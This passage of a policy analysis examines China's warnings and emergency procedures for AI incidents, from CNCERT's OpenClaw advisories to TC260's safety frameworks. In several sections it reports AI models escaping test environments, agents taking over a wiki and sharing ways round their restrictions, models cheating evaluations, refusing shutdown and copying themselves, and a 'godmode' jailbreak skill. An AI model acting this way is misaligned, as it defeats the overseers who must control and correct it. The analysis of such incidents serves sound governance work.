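OpenClaw is a free AI agent that takes instructions in everyday language and operates the user's computer. It can read files, call online services and install add-ons known as skills. It came out in November 2025, and 厦门大学嘉庚学院's *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示* counted at least 110 published vulnerabilities by the end of February 2026. By then the security company SecurityScorecard had found more than 135,000 installations exposed on the internet.

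CNCERT published a warning on its WeChat account on the evening of 10 March 2026. According to China Daily (2026), it called the default settings "extremely fragile" and pointed out that the major Chinese cloud platforms all offered OpenClaw with one-click installation. The Chinese text, in 环球网's *国家互联网应急中心发布关于OpenClaw安全应用的风险提示* (2026), describes four dangers:

- outsiders can trick the agent into revealing the user's passwords and keys;
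- the agent can misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data;
- some skills are malicious and give an attacker control of the computer;
- attackers can use published flaws to take over the system.

The second case is the only one in which the agent itself causes the harm, rather than being the target of an attack. CNCERT warned that individuals could lose photographs, chat records and access to payment accounts, and that whole business systems could stop working in finance, energy and other key industries.

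CNCERT advised users to keep the agent's control interface off the public internet, require a login, isolate the agent from the rest of the computer, protect their keys and log what the agent does. It also advised them to turn off automatic updates, install only signed add-ons from trusted sources, and apply security patches promptly. With automatic updates off, ordinary users have to remember to install patches by hand.

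On 22 March, CNCERT and the Cyberspace Security Association of China published more detailed guidance, with separate recommendations for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). Including cloud providers was sensible because they could change the settings for thousands of customers at once.

Universitas Gadjah Mada (2026) in Indonesia reports that the government went further and banned public institutions, state-owned companies and major banks from installing OpenClaw on office devices. If so, officials must have sent stricter instructions through internal channels, since the March notice contains no ban.

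Organisations in China and abroad repeated CNCERT's warning. The Shanghai college 上海建桥学院 reused much of the wording in *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* and added that people who charge to install OpenClaw might also install something malicious. Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, relayed the warning within six days in *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), and trade publications such as The Hacker News (2026) reported it in English. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore published its own *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) on 28 May, eleven weeks after CNCERT's warning.

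### Skills that break rules

On 9 June 2026 CNCERT used WeChat again, this time to warn about skills themselves. Some promised to make a model answer any question. According to Global Times, CNCERT named one skill, "godmode", which was meant to make AI models produce prohibited content. Other skills promised profits from mining cryptocurrency. They made agents download mining programs and urged users to hand over a lot of computing power.

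The danger came partly from users, because many presumably wanted what the skills advertised. CNCERT warned them of privacy leaks, suspended accounts, slower computers and legal trouble, including unwitting involvement in money laundering. It told individuals to use official sources, avoid anything that promised to remove a model's restrictions, grant as few permissions as possible and delete skills they no longer needed. It said companies should approve skills before staff install them, run agents on isolated networks and limit the data each agent can reach.

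VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) had already described malicious skills four months earlier, and CNCERT had mentioned them in March. The newer concern was what *China sounds alarm over AI ‘skills’ that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026) called a grey market in unregulated AI extensions. There is no public sign of what happened to the sellers.

A day before CNCERT's notice, the Ministry of State Security published a warning about "AI relay stations", intermediary services through which people access AI models. The ministry had begun to advise the public about AI products in parallel with CNCERT.

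### Models as the source of the incident

The subject of the warnings began to change on 5 August 2026, when the MSS issued a safety notice about the July intrusion into Hugging Face by one of OpenAI's models. The MSS warned that an uncontrolled model could attack without human instructions and leave no fixed pattern for defenders to recognise, and that a similar attack on government, finance or energy could cause serious harm. It blamed closed models in particular, because outsiders cannot see how they work, and pointed out that a Chinese open-source model had helped to analyse the attack.

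The MSS told people not to use unfamiliar foreign AI tools, not to enter identity card numbers, to check AI-generated claims against official sources and to keep classified documents away from AI. These are reasonable habits, but they would not have stopped a model from leaving its developer's test environment. Only the developer could have prevented that, and the notice contained no instructions for developers.

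On 1 September Wang Lihong, a deputy head of CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, named five main AI security challenges at a press conference for the annual cybersecurity publicity week, as reported in 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). The fuller account in Global Times lists them as the inherent weaknesses of the technology, the control of advanced models, AI agents, misuse, and "technological hegemony" by other countries. On the control of advanced models, Wang said that recent incidents at several large companies had shown the risk of losing control, with some models getting past their restrictions during safety tests and gaining unauthorised access to real external systems.

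Wang's bureau does the daily work of the national emergency office, so an official who would help coordinate a response has now publicly named loss of control as a risk. But it was one of five items on a list that also included foreign export controls and declining demand for some kinds of labour. Wang announced no new procedure for a loss of control.

Two weeks later the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named two American models as signs of a leap in hacking ability, though he did not claim that anyone had used them against China. He also called for a system to prevent and control AI risks (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

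The MSS wrote about OpenAI again in a WeChat article of 17 September, summarised in Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks* (2026). The article described how a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki for programmers in May and June. While working on test tasks, the agents posted more than 10,000 messages there, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. When the administrators started deleting pages, the agents set up replacements.

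The MSS criticised the companies involved for slow disclosure. By its account, they noticed the unusual activity within weeks but published no details or specific warning at the time, and similar activity appeared on another platform a few months later. The ministry advised anyone whose agent exceeds its authority to stop the agent immediately and preserve the records.

The criticism seems fair, since other website owners could have watched for the same behaviour if they had known about it. It also applies to China's own reporting measures, which would not require a Chinese developer to tell the public, and probably not the authorities, about the takeover of one foreign wiki.

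### Speed, detail and reach

| Subject | Who warned the public | AI's part | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on DeepSeek | XLab, through the press | Target | About 25 days after the attacks began, and two days after DeepSeek's own announcement |
| Exposed Ollama servers | QiAnXin, the vulnerability database and NSFocus | Target | During the rush to install models |
| OpenClaw | CNCERT, on WeChat | Target and source | 33 days after VirusTotal described malicious skills |
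| Skills for bypassing restrictions and mining | CNCERT, on WeChat | Target and tool | Unclear when CNCERT found them |
| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | MSS, on WeChat | Source | About three months after the events |

CNCERT took weeks to warn about OpenClaw, whereas it published its WannaCry manual within two days of the outbreak. The two cases are not fully comparable, because WannaCry was already locking computers while the OpenClaw problem had grown gradually. CNCERT was faster than Singapore but slower than private researchers. Chinese officials commented on the incidents at OpenAI after they had become public abroad, so those articles don't show that China could detect such an incident itself.

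The warnings also became less useful as their subject moved from the targets of attacks to the sources. An administrator could follow most of the March advice in an afternoon. The June notice was specific about habits but seems to have named only one skill, so it would not have helped companies search their computers for the others. The September article explained the danger well, but its practical advice amounted to stopping the agent and saving the logs.

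It is hard to know how many people acted on these warnings. The Shanghai college put the number of exposed OpenClaw installations worldwide at more than 340,000, well above SecurityScorecard's February count. The two figures may come from different methods, and the number of users was growing quickly, so the difference does not show that CNCERT failed. Colleges' reuse of CNCERT's text is better evidence that it reached the people who manage networks.

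### No colours and no response levels

None of these warnings appears to have carried one of the four warning colours. CNCERT called its March notice a "risk reminder", and the notice had none of the details that the 2017 plan requires in a formal warning, such as a deadline for precautions. It therefore did not oblige any official to act and left any response to its readers.

CNCERT could have issued a blue warning on its own judgement under the 2009 telecoms rules. It may have chosen an informal warning because that was quicker and did not require anyone to decide how serious the threat was. Officials may also have issued a coloured warning internally, and the reported ban on office installations shows that some instructions were not made public.

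There is no public sign of a response level either. One was probably unnecessary for OpenClaw and the skills, where the remedy was better settings and more careful users. The MSS articles are outside the warning procedure because the MSS has no role in it under the 2017 plan.

The police, rather than CNCERT, handle cases of people using AI to spread false stories, in keeping with the national plan's separate treatment of information content. In the first half of 2026 the police handled more than 170 cases of AI-generated rumours and punished more than 190 people, according to IT之家's *公安部网安局公布 10 起 AI 造谣典型案例* (2026). The examples the MPS published in November included a fake video of a glass bridge collapsing.

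### Failures by Chinese developers

No Chinese agency appears to have publicly warned about a Chinese AI developer's own safety failure. The public record shows DeepSeek as a victim, Ollama and OpenClaw come from outside China, and both incidents that the MSS described involved OpenAI. The closest exception is in the same magazine issue, where QiAnXin, a private company, cited tests in which DeepSeek's model failed to resist manipulation 86% of the time and produced offensive, discriminatory or harmful content 68% of the time.

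Chinese developers may not yet have had an incident like OpenAI's, or companies may have reported such incidents to the authorities without anyone publishing them. Which explanation is right cannot be determined from public records. Kevin Xu, who runs a technology hedge fund in the United States, told AFP that AI safety problems in the two countries are mostly similar but don't "go viral in public in China", according to Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026).

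In October 2026, India's national computer emergency team issued a "critical" advisory that distinguished intrusions by AI agents under evaluation from attacks by criminals using AI, according to ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026). The team knew about the intrusions by agents under evaluation only because AI developers had disclosed them. None of the affected Indian organisations had noticed. Chinese organisations would probably be no better at detecting such intrusions, so CNCERT would depend just as heavily on developers, including foreign ones.

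Chinese officials have also said little when AI was used to target a Chinese product. In September a small team in California announced that it had used AI to build a program that could compromise millions of accounts on WeChat, the messaging service on which CNCERT publishes its warnings. On 9 September a journalist asked the foreign ministry about it, mentioning that the weakness had reportedly been repaired. A ministry spokeswoman replied that she was not familiar with the company's case.

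ARTEX, an open-source program for testing network defences with AI, is a more serious case. Criminals have used it since at least August 2026 to attack banks, governments and hospitals, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026). One campaign took the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The program also works with American models, but the attackers' installations that analysts examined mostly ran on Chinese ones, especially DeepSeek's, which were cheap and capable and had few visible safeguards against this use.

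On 8 October a journalist asked the foreign ministry about an American company's claim that Chinese individuals and organisations had used AI tools against South Korean financial firms. The claim probably referred to the same campaign. The spokeswoman said that she did not know the details and that China opposes hacking and punishes it by law. CNCERT is not known to have issued a public warning about ARTEX. A notice like the one on OpenClaw would have been easy to write, and Chinese companies with the same weak points as the Korean ones could have used it. Neither Chinese officials nor DeepSeek has announced any request that the company strengthen its model's safeguards.

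## Proposals and documents that extend the system to AI

Chinese leaders asked for an AI emergency system more than a year before state security officials began writing publicly about runaway models. Since then, regulators and standards bodies have adapted several cyber procedures to AI. Most of the resulting documents cover how companies should prepare, and few require anyone to act once an emergency has begun.

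### What the official mandate requires

Some Chinese experts had wanted institutions as well as procedures. In September 2024 the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Hongjiang and the governance scholar Xue Lan, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, signed an international statement. According to Zhang and colleagues, the statement called on governments to set up institutions for AI emergency preparedness. Xi Jinping's instruction to the Politburo came seven months later. The table lists the measures called for in the main official texts.

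| Document | What it asks for | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI services (August 2023) | Registration and a security assessment before release | Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| National overall emergency plan (February 2025) | Monitoring of AI safety, among more than twenty other subjects | Officials, with no agency in the lead |
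| Xi's Politburo speech (April 2025) | Systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Officials, as a political instruction |
| State Council white paper on national security (2025) | "Agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response" | Nobody in particular |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (in force January 2026) | Stronger risk monitoring, assessment and supervision | The state |
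| Policy on AI agents (May 2026) | The ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour | Developers |

Xi's speech has probably had the most influence because ministries plan their work around such instructions, but companies cannot be in breach of it. In 2025, AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, described Article 20 as mainly a policy signal and noted that legislators were adding AI to existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

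The Interim Measures give CAC its strongest control over developers, because providers they cover must pass the assessment before launching. But the assessment deals with matters such as core socialist values, discrimination and reliability. A related national standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks to test for and calls for providers to have a way of responding quickly to emergencies. The standard is only recommended, and most of its risks concern the content of a model's output.

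The policy on agents is more relevant. CAC, the economic planning agency and MIIT issued it jointly, and it names "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. Under the policy, users should also know when an agent has made a decision on its own and should keep the final say. Officials have begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, called the first of its kind in the world. If the standard includes emergency measures, it could matter more than anything in the table because companies would have to comply.

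### TC260's emergency guide for generative AI services

The document that most directly extends the cyber system to AI is a guide by TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity. TC260 published a draft in December 2024 and adopted the final text on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. It released the guide a week later. The guide is for companies that offer generative AI services and the departments that handle their incidents.

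Summaries of the guide disagree about how many types of incident it covers. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) counts ten, whereas AI Safety in China lists three. Both are probably right. According to Lexis China's *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025), TC260 took its categories from the 2023 national standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents, the successor to the guide behind the 2017 plan's seven categories. The newsletter's three are most likely the ones that matter most for AI services:

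- **Content.** The model produces illegal or harmful material. TC260 also puts a model that shares techniques for hacking or stealing data here.
- **Data.** Somebody leaks or alters data, or "poisons" it, which means planting false examples in the material a model learns from.
- **Cyberattacks.** Somebody tampers with the model or floods the service with traffic.

Including content departs from the 2017 plan, which leaves the response to information-content incidents to a separate plan. A company that runs a chatbot now has one procedure for both a data leak and a wave of false stories, but officials still have two, and which office takes charge may depend on how the company labels the incident.

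### How the guide grades an incident

An incident's severity depends on the importance of the affected service or data, the loss to the business, and the harm to society. These factors place it at one of four levels, which match those of the cyber system. AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the highest level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of the second.

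The first example suggests that harm to society can put an incident at the top level by itself, since a flood of convincing false stories can occur without interrupting the service or costing the company anything. This avoids part of the problem with local cyber plans that measure a loss by whether the victim can afford it. But applying the factors still requires judgement, and the company makes the first assessment of its own product.

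### The four stages, and a leaking chatbot

The guide's four stages are preparation, monitoring and early warning, emergency handling, and review and improvement. TC260 took the management steps for the preparation stage from an older standard on handling cyber incidents. An example of an AI incident would be a company's health chatbot starting to include details from other people's conversations in its replies.

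1. **Preparation.** Before anything goes wrong, the company has written a plan for leaks, appointed an incident response team, trained it and held a drill. It also keeps lists of keywords and a library of test questions, and updates them regularly.
2. **Monitoring and early warning.** Software watches what goes into the model and what comes out, along with the model's parameters and the traffic on the system. It raises an alert when replies start to contain strangers' names.
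3. **Emergency handling.** The team confirms the leak, grades it, activates the plan and suspends the service. It then looks for the cause. A fault in the software that stores conversations may take an hour to fix. If the model has memorised the conversations during training, the company may have to retrain it. Either way, the team tests the service before restoring it.
4. **Review and improvement.** The company audits its response, adds the failure to its test library and changes its plan and training.

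AI differs from ordinary software in the third stage. During WannaCry, a patch already existed and anyone could install it. Retraining a large model can take weeks, so the practical remedy is to switch the service off or restrict it. A company with many paying customers will be slow to do that.

Under the guide, providers should report incidents at the third level or above immediately and general incidents through a routine procedure. The 2025 reporting measures, which took effect less than seven weeks after TC260 adopted the guide, also start at the third level, but they define it with numerical thresholds, such as a leak affecting more than a million people. A smaller leak of very sensitive conversations could therefore call for an immediate report under the guide but none under the measures. Because the guide is only advice, a company could decline to make that report without breaking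 the law.

AI Safety in China found only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks in the guide, and none to loss of control or to other dangerous kinds of misuse. It still said the procedures would build capacity that companies could later use for more serious events. That seems right for the response team and the monitoring, which a company would need in any emergency, but it is less clear for keyword lists, which would not reveal a model quietly copying itself.

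China is also taking this approach to an international standards body. In August 2026, MIIT, two Chinese companies and a South Korean university submitted a revised draft of guidelines on security incidents in generative AI services to the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecoms (*2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management*, 2026). MIIT's involvement is a small sign that CAC is not the only Chinese agency working on the subject.

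### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework is broader than the guide and is not binding. TC260 has published a version each September since 2024, during the national cybersecurity publicity week.

Version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework (2024) divided risks into three groups. The first covered risks inherent in the technology, such as biased training data, and the second covered risks from its use, such as deepfakes or help with nuclear and biochemical weapons. The third covered indirect effects on society, including the possibility of AI becoming self-aware and escaping human control. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, this group also included job losses, data centres' electricity use, and students' over-reliance on AI. The framework set out principles and general countermeasures,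 and Geopolitechs compared it to a declaration.

Version 2.0 (2025) kept this structure and added principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260 grades a risk by what the AI is used for, how widely it is used, and how capable the system is. Loss of control had been a marginal topic, but the drafters now added a principle on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control, as China Daily reported, and an appendix required that people keep ultimate control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the document about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

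For emergencies, the most useful additions in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 were its recommendations that developers be able to return to an earlier version of a model and that systems have a kill switch. An official would most want to order a rollback or shutdown in the first hour of an emergency, but neither would affect copies that other people had already downloaded.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) appeared on 14 September. Its preface describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks. The new risks it lists include automated, large-scale hacking and the spread of danger from networks into the physical world. It also discusses AI that improves itself, and raises the question of whether the speed and direction of the technology might exceed what people can foresee and control. Earlier versions gave that concern less prominence, but version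 3.0 still calls only for "attention and vigilance".

The framework also covers the possibility of an advanced AI system obtaining resources, copying itself and seeking power, according to Outlook India. The South Korean news site OhmyNews reported that version 3.0's drafters discussed actual cases, including models that cheated in evaluations and refused shutdown orders.

The largest addition is an appendix on managing AI agents. As OhmyNews describes it, each agent should have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, and a person should approve its high-risk actions. When an organisation retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and stop any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff.

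These habits would greatly help responders. If an agent had a registered identity, CNCERT could quickly find out who was running it. The operator could then cut off the agent's access by cancelling its password, without shutting down a whole data centre. They would help less if the agent were using a stolen password, as the agent in the proposed AI drill does.

Version 3.0 also uses five grades of risk, which describe a system before anything has happened. Officials will have to keep these separate from the four incident levels, which describe the harm or threat from a particular event. For example, a hospital's diagnostic model might have a high risk grade and never cause an incident, while an AI office assistant that seems harmless might delete a ministry's files.

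One of the framework's five principles mentions "coordinated response", but none of its chapters is about emergencies. The chapters cover risks, technical countermeasures, governance measures and guidelines for those who develop, deploy, run or use AI. One governance measure is a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial scheme in which companies that meet certain conditions can be exempt from liability. Such a scheme might give officials early experience of how unfamiliar systems fail. It is unrelated to the closed test environment that OpenAI's model escaped from. A company would still need TC260's 2025 guide for the steps of a response.

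### CNCERT's place in the drafting

CAC's announcement, which Geopolitechs translated, credited CNCERT with organising AI institutions, research institutes and companies to write version 2.0. *New AI safety governance framework unveiled* (Jiang, 2025) named CNCERT first among the developers.

The announcement of version 3.0, by contrast, does not name CNCERT. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists only TC260, which organised the work under CAC's guidance, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, and CAC's own data and technology support centre. OhmyNews reports that 26 institutes, universities and companies took part, so CNCERT may well have been one of them. The change may only reflect who had staff available that year, but it counts against the assumption that CNCERT is becoming the national technical body for AI as it is for networks.

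None of the official documents discussed here appears to name CNCERT or any other body to lead the response to an AI emergency. CAC is in the strongest position to lead one because it guides TC260, receives incident reports and assesses models before release.

### Developers' safety thresholds as early warnings

Zhang and colleagues propose using frontier safety policies in the early phases of the emergency system. In such a policy, a developer specifies dangerous abilities its models might acquire, the tests it will run for them, and the precautions it will take if a model reaches a given threshold. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025.

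According to the paper, these policies match the first two phases of Chinese emergency management. Writing the thresholds and planning the precautions is part of prevention and preparedness, and testing models at set intervals is part of monitoring and early warning. For example, a developer might decide in advance to restrict access to a model and store its parameters more securely if the model can break into a well-defended network without help. When a test shows that ability, the staff carry out a decision they had time to consider.

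In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk. If a model crosses a red line, its developer may have to stop developing it or keep it from the public. One red line for biology concerns lowering the barriers to obtaining harmful agents. According to AI Safety in China, more than half of the 21 language models in one of the laboratory's studies showed a tendency towards uncontrolled copying. The researchers had built situations that might lead a model to copy itself, such as a cut in its computing resources, so the result does not show how often this would happen in normal use.

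The proposal would use procedures that CAC already runs. A provider must submit documents and pass a security assessment to register a model. Zhang and colleagues would add a frontier safety policy to the documents and tests for catastrophic risks, perhaps the Shanghai laboratory's, to the assessment. Regulators could prescribe thresholds or let developers choose their own. There is some precedent in an earlier version of the national standard, from February 2024, which included an instruction for providers to pay attention to AI that copies itself, writes malware or makes biological or chemical weapons. That passage does not seem to be in the 2025 standard.

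This modest, practical suggestion would give officials information they now lack. If developers had to tell CAC when a model crossed a threshold, the emergency office could issue a warning under the 2017 plan before anyone was harmed. The paper does not connect thresholds to warning colours, but doing so would be a small step.

The main weakness is that registration comes shortly before a public release, while a developer can lose control of a model during testing, months earlier. A company might also use a model only internally and never register it. To cover these cases, regulators would have to apply the duty when a developer trains or tests a model above a certain capability, which would be a much larger change.

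Companies have also been slow to keep such voluntary promises. Three Chinese developers, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, signed international commitments in Seoul in May 2024 that included publishing a safety framework, but none had done so by December 2025. In Concordia AI's survey of thirteen Chinese developers, only three had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but did not release the findings. Western companies have been unreliable too. Eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published a framework, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development in February 2026. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to make the policies compulsory.

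They also acknowledge that thresholds catch only dangers that somebody has thought to test for, and that self-assessment gives companies an incentive to underreport. For the later phases they suggest restricting access to a dangerous model, calling in outside experts whom the authorities have vetted in advance, and holding "blameless" reviews, which look for causes without punishing anyone. Such reviews fit badly with the 2017 plan, which requires every investigation report to identify who was responsible.

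China's reporting deadlines of one to four hours are far shorter than those in California, New York and the EU. California requires large developers to report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and from 2027 New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The EU's code of practice gives companies two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But California and New York also require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading their control, and China does not.

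### The minister of state security's call

Chen Yixin treated the subject as a matter of national defence in a September 2026 article, which named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to Outlook India, he saw them as a serious danger to the networks China most depends on and wanted the country to strengthen all areas of AI security.

This argument concerns foreign models used by an adversary, so it supports better network defences and more intelligence work. It has little bearing on a Chinese developer that loses control of its own model. Reports of the article do not mention a lead agency. The MSS has no named role in the 2017 plan, and its minister's call may partly be a bid for one. If the MSS gained a leading role, developers might become more cautious about disclosing failures that an intelligence agency could exploit.

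### The case for building on CNCERT

Zhang and colleagues want dedicated channels for developers to report incidents to the authorities, but do not say who should run them. CNCERT is the obvious candidate. It already receives reports through the 12387 hotline, has branches in every province, and has contacts at the carriers, cloud companies and security firms that would have to act. A new agency would need years to build the same contacts.

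The best argument for CNCERT is that, in the first hours, a victim usually cannot tell whether a criminal or an AI agent broke in. If AI incidents had a separate hotline, the victim would have to guess which office to call, and a wrong guess would split the evidence between the two. With a single channel, the same analysts could see that an intrusion in one province and an unusual burst of server rentals in another might be connected.

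CNCERT has also begun to do this work by issuing warnings about OpenClaw. In February 2026, before CNCERT's March notice, MIIT's vulnerability database published a warning that the agent's ability to act continuously and make its own decisions could lead to unauthorised operations. In March an industry alliance told organisations to monitor agents and shut down any that behaved abnormally. A user could therefore have received three sets of advice about the same program, which is a reason to give one body the job, though not necessarily CNCERT.

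### The case for a separate body

The first argument against CNCERT is that its analysts' expertise is in network addresses, malicious files and software flaws. Han Honggui, a computer science dean at Beijing University of Technology, wrote in the Central Party School's newspaper in 2025 that traditional defences are slow and depend on fixed rules, and that AI-written malware can easily get past tools that look for known signatures. Han wanted to use AI to improve network defence, not to replace any agency. But his criticism applies even more strongly when a model misbehaves without any malware. In that case, someone has to read the developer's logs, question the model and judge whether it is pursuing something nobody asked for.

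A body responsible for AI could also work with the National Health Commission from the start if a model helped someone spread a disease.

CNCERT works under CAC, which approves models for release and punishes late reports. An engineer might be more willing to tell an independent safety institute about a near miss than to tell the regulator that can block the company's next product. The institute would have this advantage only if the law protected what people told it and did not require it to pass everything to CAC.

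China has several organisations that might grow into such a body, but none has emergency duties. The China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions, convened the session at which companies updated their voluntary safety commitments in July 2025. Geopolitechs expected a planned international organisation for AI cooperation to replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety. That organisation would focus on international diplomacy and standards, and is unlikely to provide round-the-clock emergency response. Xue Lan and two colleagues have argued that bureaucratic regulators inherently struggle to keep up with rapid technical change, and a new agency could soon have the same problem.

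Dividing the work between CNCERT and a model-testing laboratory seems more promising than choosing one. CNCERT could receive all reports and send out warnings, with the laboratory on call as a certified support team. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has the most relevant published tests. CAICT, MIIT's research academy, also has some experience, having evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen for a November 2025 report. It rated two as high risk, partly out of concern that they could help amateurs produce complete attack programs.

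Neither laboratory has the legal power to demand a developer's logs or access to its model, so CAC would have to ask on the laboratory's behalf. CAC's power to ask depends on there being a risk of a cybersecurity incident, and none of the documents issued since 2025 makes clear whether a model misbehaving on its owner's servers counts as such an incident.

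## CERT partnerships abroad and public accusations of foreign hacking

An AI emergency could easily begin in one country and do its damage in another, and the governments involved would have to decide whether to believe each other. Foreign responders know CNCERT better than any other Chinese body because it has worked with them for more than twenty years. But since December 2024 it has also publicly accused US intelligence agencies of hacking, which makes its statements harder to accept without verification.

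### Partners and joint drills

CNCERT joined FIRST, the worldwide forum of incident response teams, in 2002, and helped found APCERT. According to a State Council white paper of November 2022, CNCERT had 274 partner teams in 81 countries and regions as of 2021 and had signed memoranda with 33 of them. The other 241 partnerships are presumably looser. The count does not show how often the partners communicate or how quickly they respond.

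CNCERT's arrangement with the national teams of Japan and South Korea is one of its closer partnerships. The three teams signed a memorandum on serious incidents in 2011 and have met regularly since. They continued to meet after Japanese police linked a Chinese military unit in April 2021 to attacks on about 200 Japanese organisations, including the space agency.

APCERT runs an annual drill in which the organisers email an invented case to each team, which analyses the samples and contacts the others as it would in a real incident. The 2023 drill simulated an attack through a software supplier. Teams from Taiwan and Australia are members alongside CNCERT, so the drills bring together people whose governments otherwise cooperate little.

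The 2017 plan gives these contacts little support. Under its clause on international cooperation, the departments concerned are to open channels abroad, sign agreements and, "when necessary", deal with incidents jointly. The plan does not specify who decides when joint handling is necessary or what that person may disclose.

Outside political pressure can also break these links. FIRST, which is registered in the United States, suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export restrictions. In March 2022 it suspended all its Russian and Belarusian members. Neither action affected CNCERT, but a serious dispute over AI could bring sanctions when the two sides most needed to talk.

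### How a routine request works

Suppose a bank in Singapore finds a copy of its login page on a server in Guangdong. Singapore's national team emails CNCERT the address, the time and a screenshot. CNCERT checks that the page is fraudulent, asks the hosting company to remove it, and tells the Singapore team the result. Teams often mark such messages with the Traffic Light Protocol, a FIRST standard whose colours show how widely the recipient may share the contents. These colours are unrelated to China's warning colours.

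Nobody in this exchange has to identify the criminal or decide whether a government is involved, and Singapore can check the result by reopening the page. This is probably why such cooperation continues when political relations are bad.

Published figures on these requests are scarce and old. In June 2013 Huang Chengqing, then CNCERT's director, told China Daily that the team had received 32 cases from the United States in the first four months of that year. That is eight a month, a modest number for two countries of that size. By his own account, the team had dealt with most of the cases promptly, except for a few that lacked sufficient proof.

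A foreign team could use the same procedure against an AI agent that attacked its networks from a rented Chinese server, since the request would again consist of an address and some logs. The procedure would be much less suited to a case where a Chinese developer lost control of its model. The foreign team would want to know whether the developer could still stop the model, and it could not check the answer by reloading a page, as it can after a website takedown.

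### Who has accused whom

In the same 2013 interview, Huang said that CNCERT had "mountains of data" it could use to accuse the United States, but that doing so would not help solve the problem. He complained that the Americans had publicised cases without telling CNCERT first. For the next eleven years, CNCERT mostly left it to others to accuse specific foreign agencies by name.

The National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (the virus centre), which is based in Tianjin and works with the police, became the most active of them. Its name is easy to confuse with CNCERT's. In June 2022 Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does a lot of aerospace and defence research, announced that foreign hackers had sent its staff phishing emails, and local police opened a case. On 5 September the virus centre and Qihoo 360 blamed a hacking unit of the US National Security Agency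 (NSA), which they said had used 41 different tools against the university.

CNCERT made its own accusation on 18 December 2024, in a notice describing two attacks on Chinese organisations by suspected US intelligence agencies. In one, the intruders entered a research institute for advanced materials through its document management system and used a software update to infect more than 270 computers. In the other, intruders used flaws in Microsoft's email server to get into a large energy and technology company. CNCERT published longer reports on both in January 2025, and in April it described an attack on a supplier of commercial encryption products.

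The MSS and CNCERT now divide the work of making public accusations. On 19 October 2025, for example, the MSS accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center, which produces China's standard time. It said the NSA had broken into staff phones from March 2022 and later into the centre's computers, and had tried to reach the system that distributes precise time. CNCERT published the technical analysis the same day.

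| Case | Who made the accusation | CNCERT's public part |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, September 2022 | Virus centre and Qihoo 360, after a police investigation | None |
| Materials institute and energy company, December 2024 | CNCERT | Author |
| Encryption supplier, April 2025 | CNCERT | Author |
| Asian Winter Games in Harbin, April 2025 | Harbin police, who named three alleged NSA employees | None; the virus centre published a report |
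| National Time Service Center, October 2025 | MSS | Technical report |
| Theft of bitcoin from a mining pool, November 2025 | Virus centre | None |

The virus centre has also disputed accusations against China. In three reports in 2024, it argued that American agencies had invented the story of Volt Typhoon, a group that the United States and its allies accuse of hiding in critical infrastructure on China's behalf. CNCERT did not put its name to those reports, so it would be unfair for a foreign partner to judge CNCERT by them.

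### The evidence and what analysts made of it

The virus centre's 2022 case against the NSA rested mainly on the tools used and the timing of the attacks. It said that 16 of the 41 tools were identical to NSA tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked, and that 23 more were very similar. It also found that 98% of the attacks took place during office hours on the American east coast, and none on major US holidays.

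The identical tools prove little on their own, because anyone could use them after the leak, as WannaCry showed. Related tools that never leaked would be much stronger evidence, because an outsider would have trouble producing them, but other researchers would need the files to confirm the similarity. The working hours also support the attribution, though a careful intruder can imitate them.

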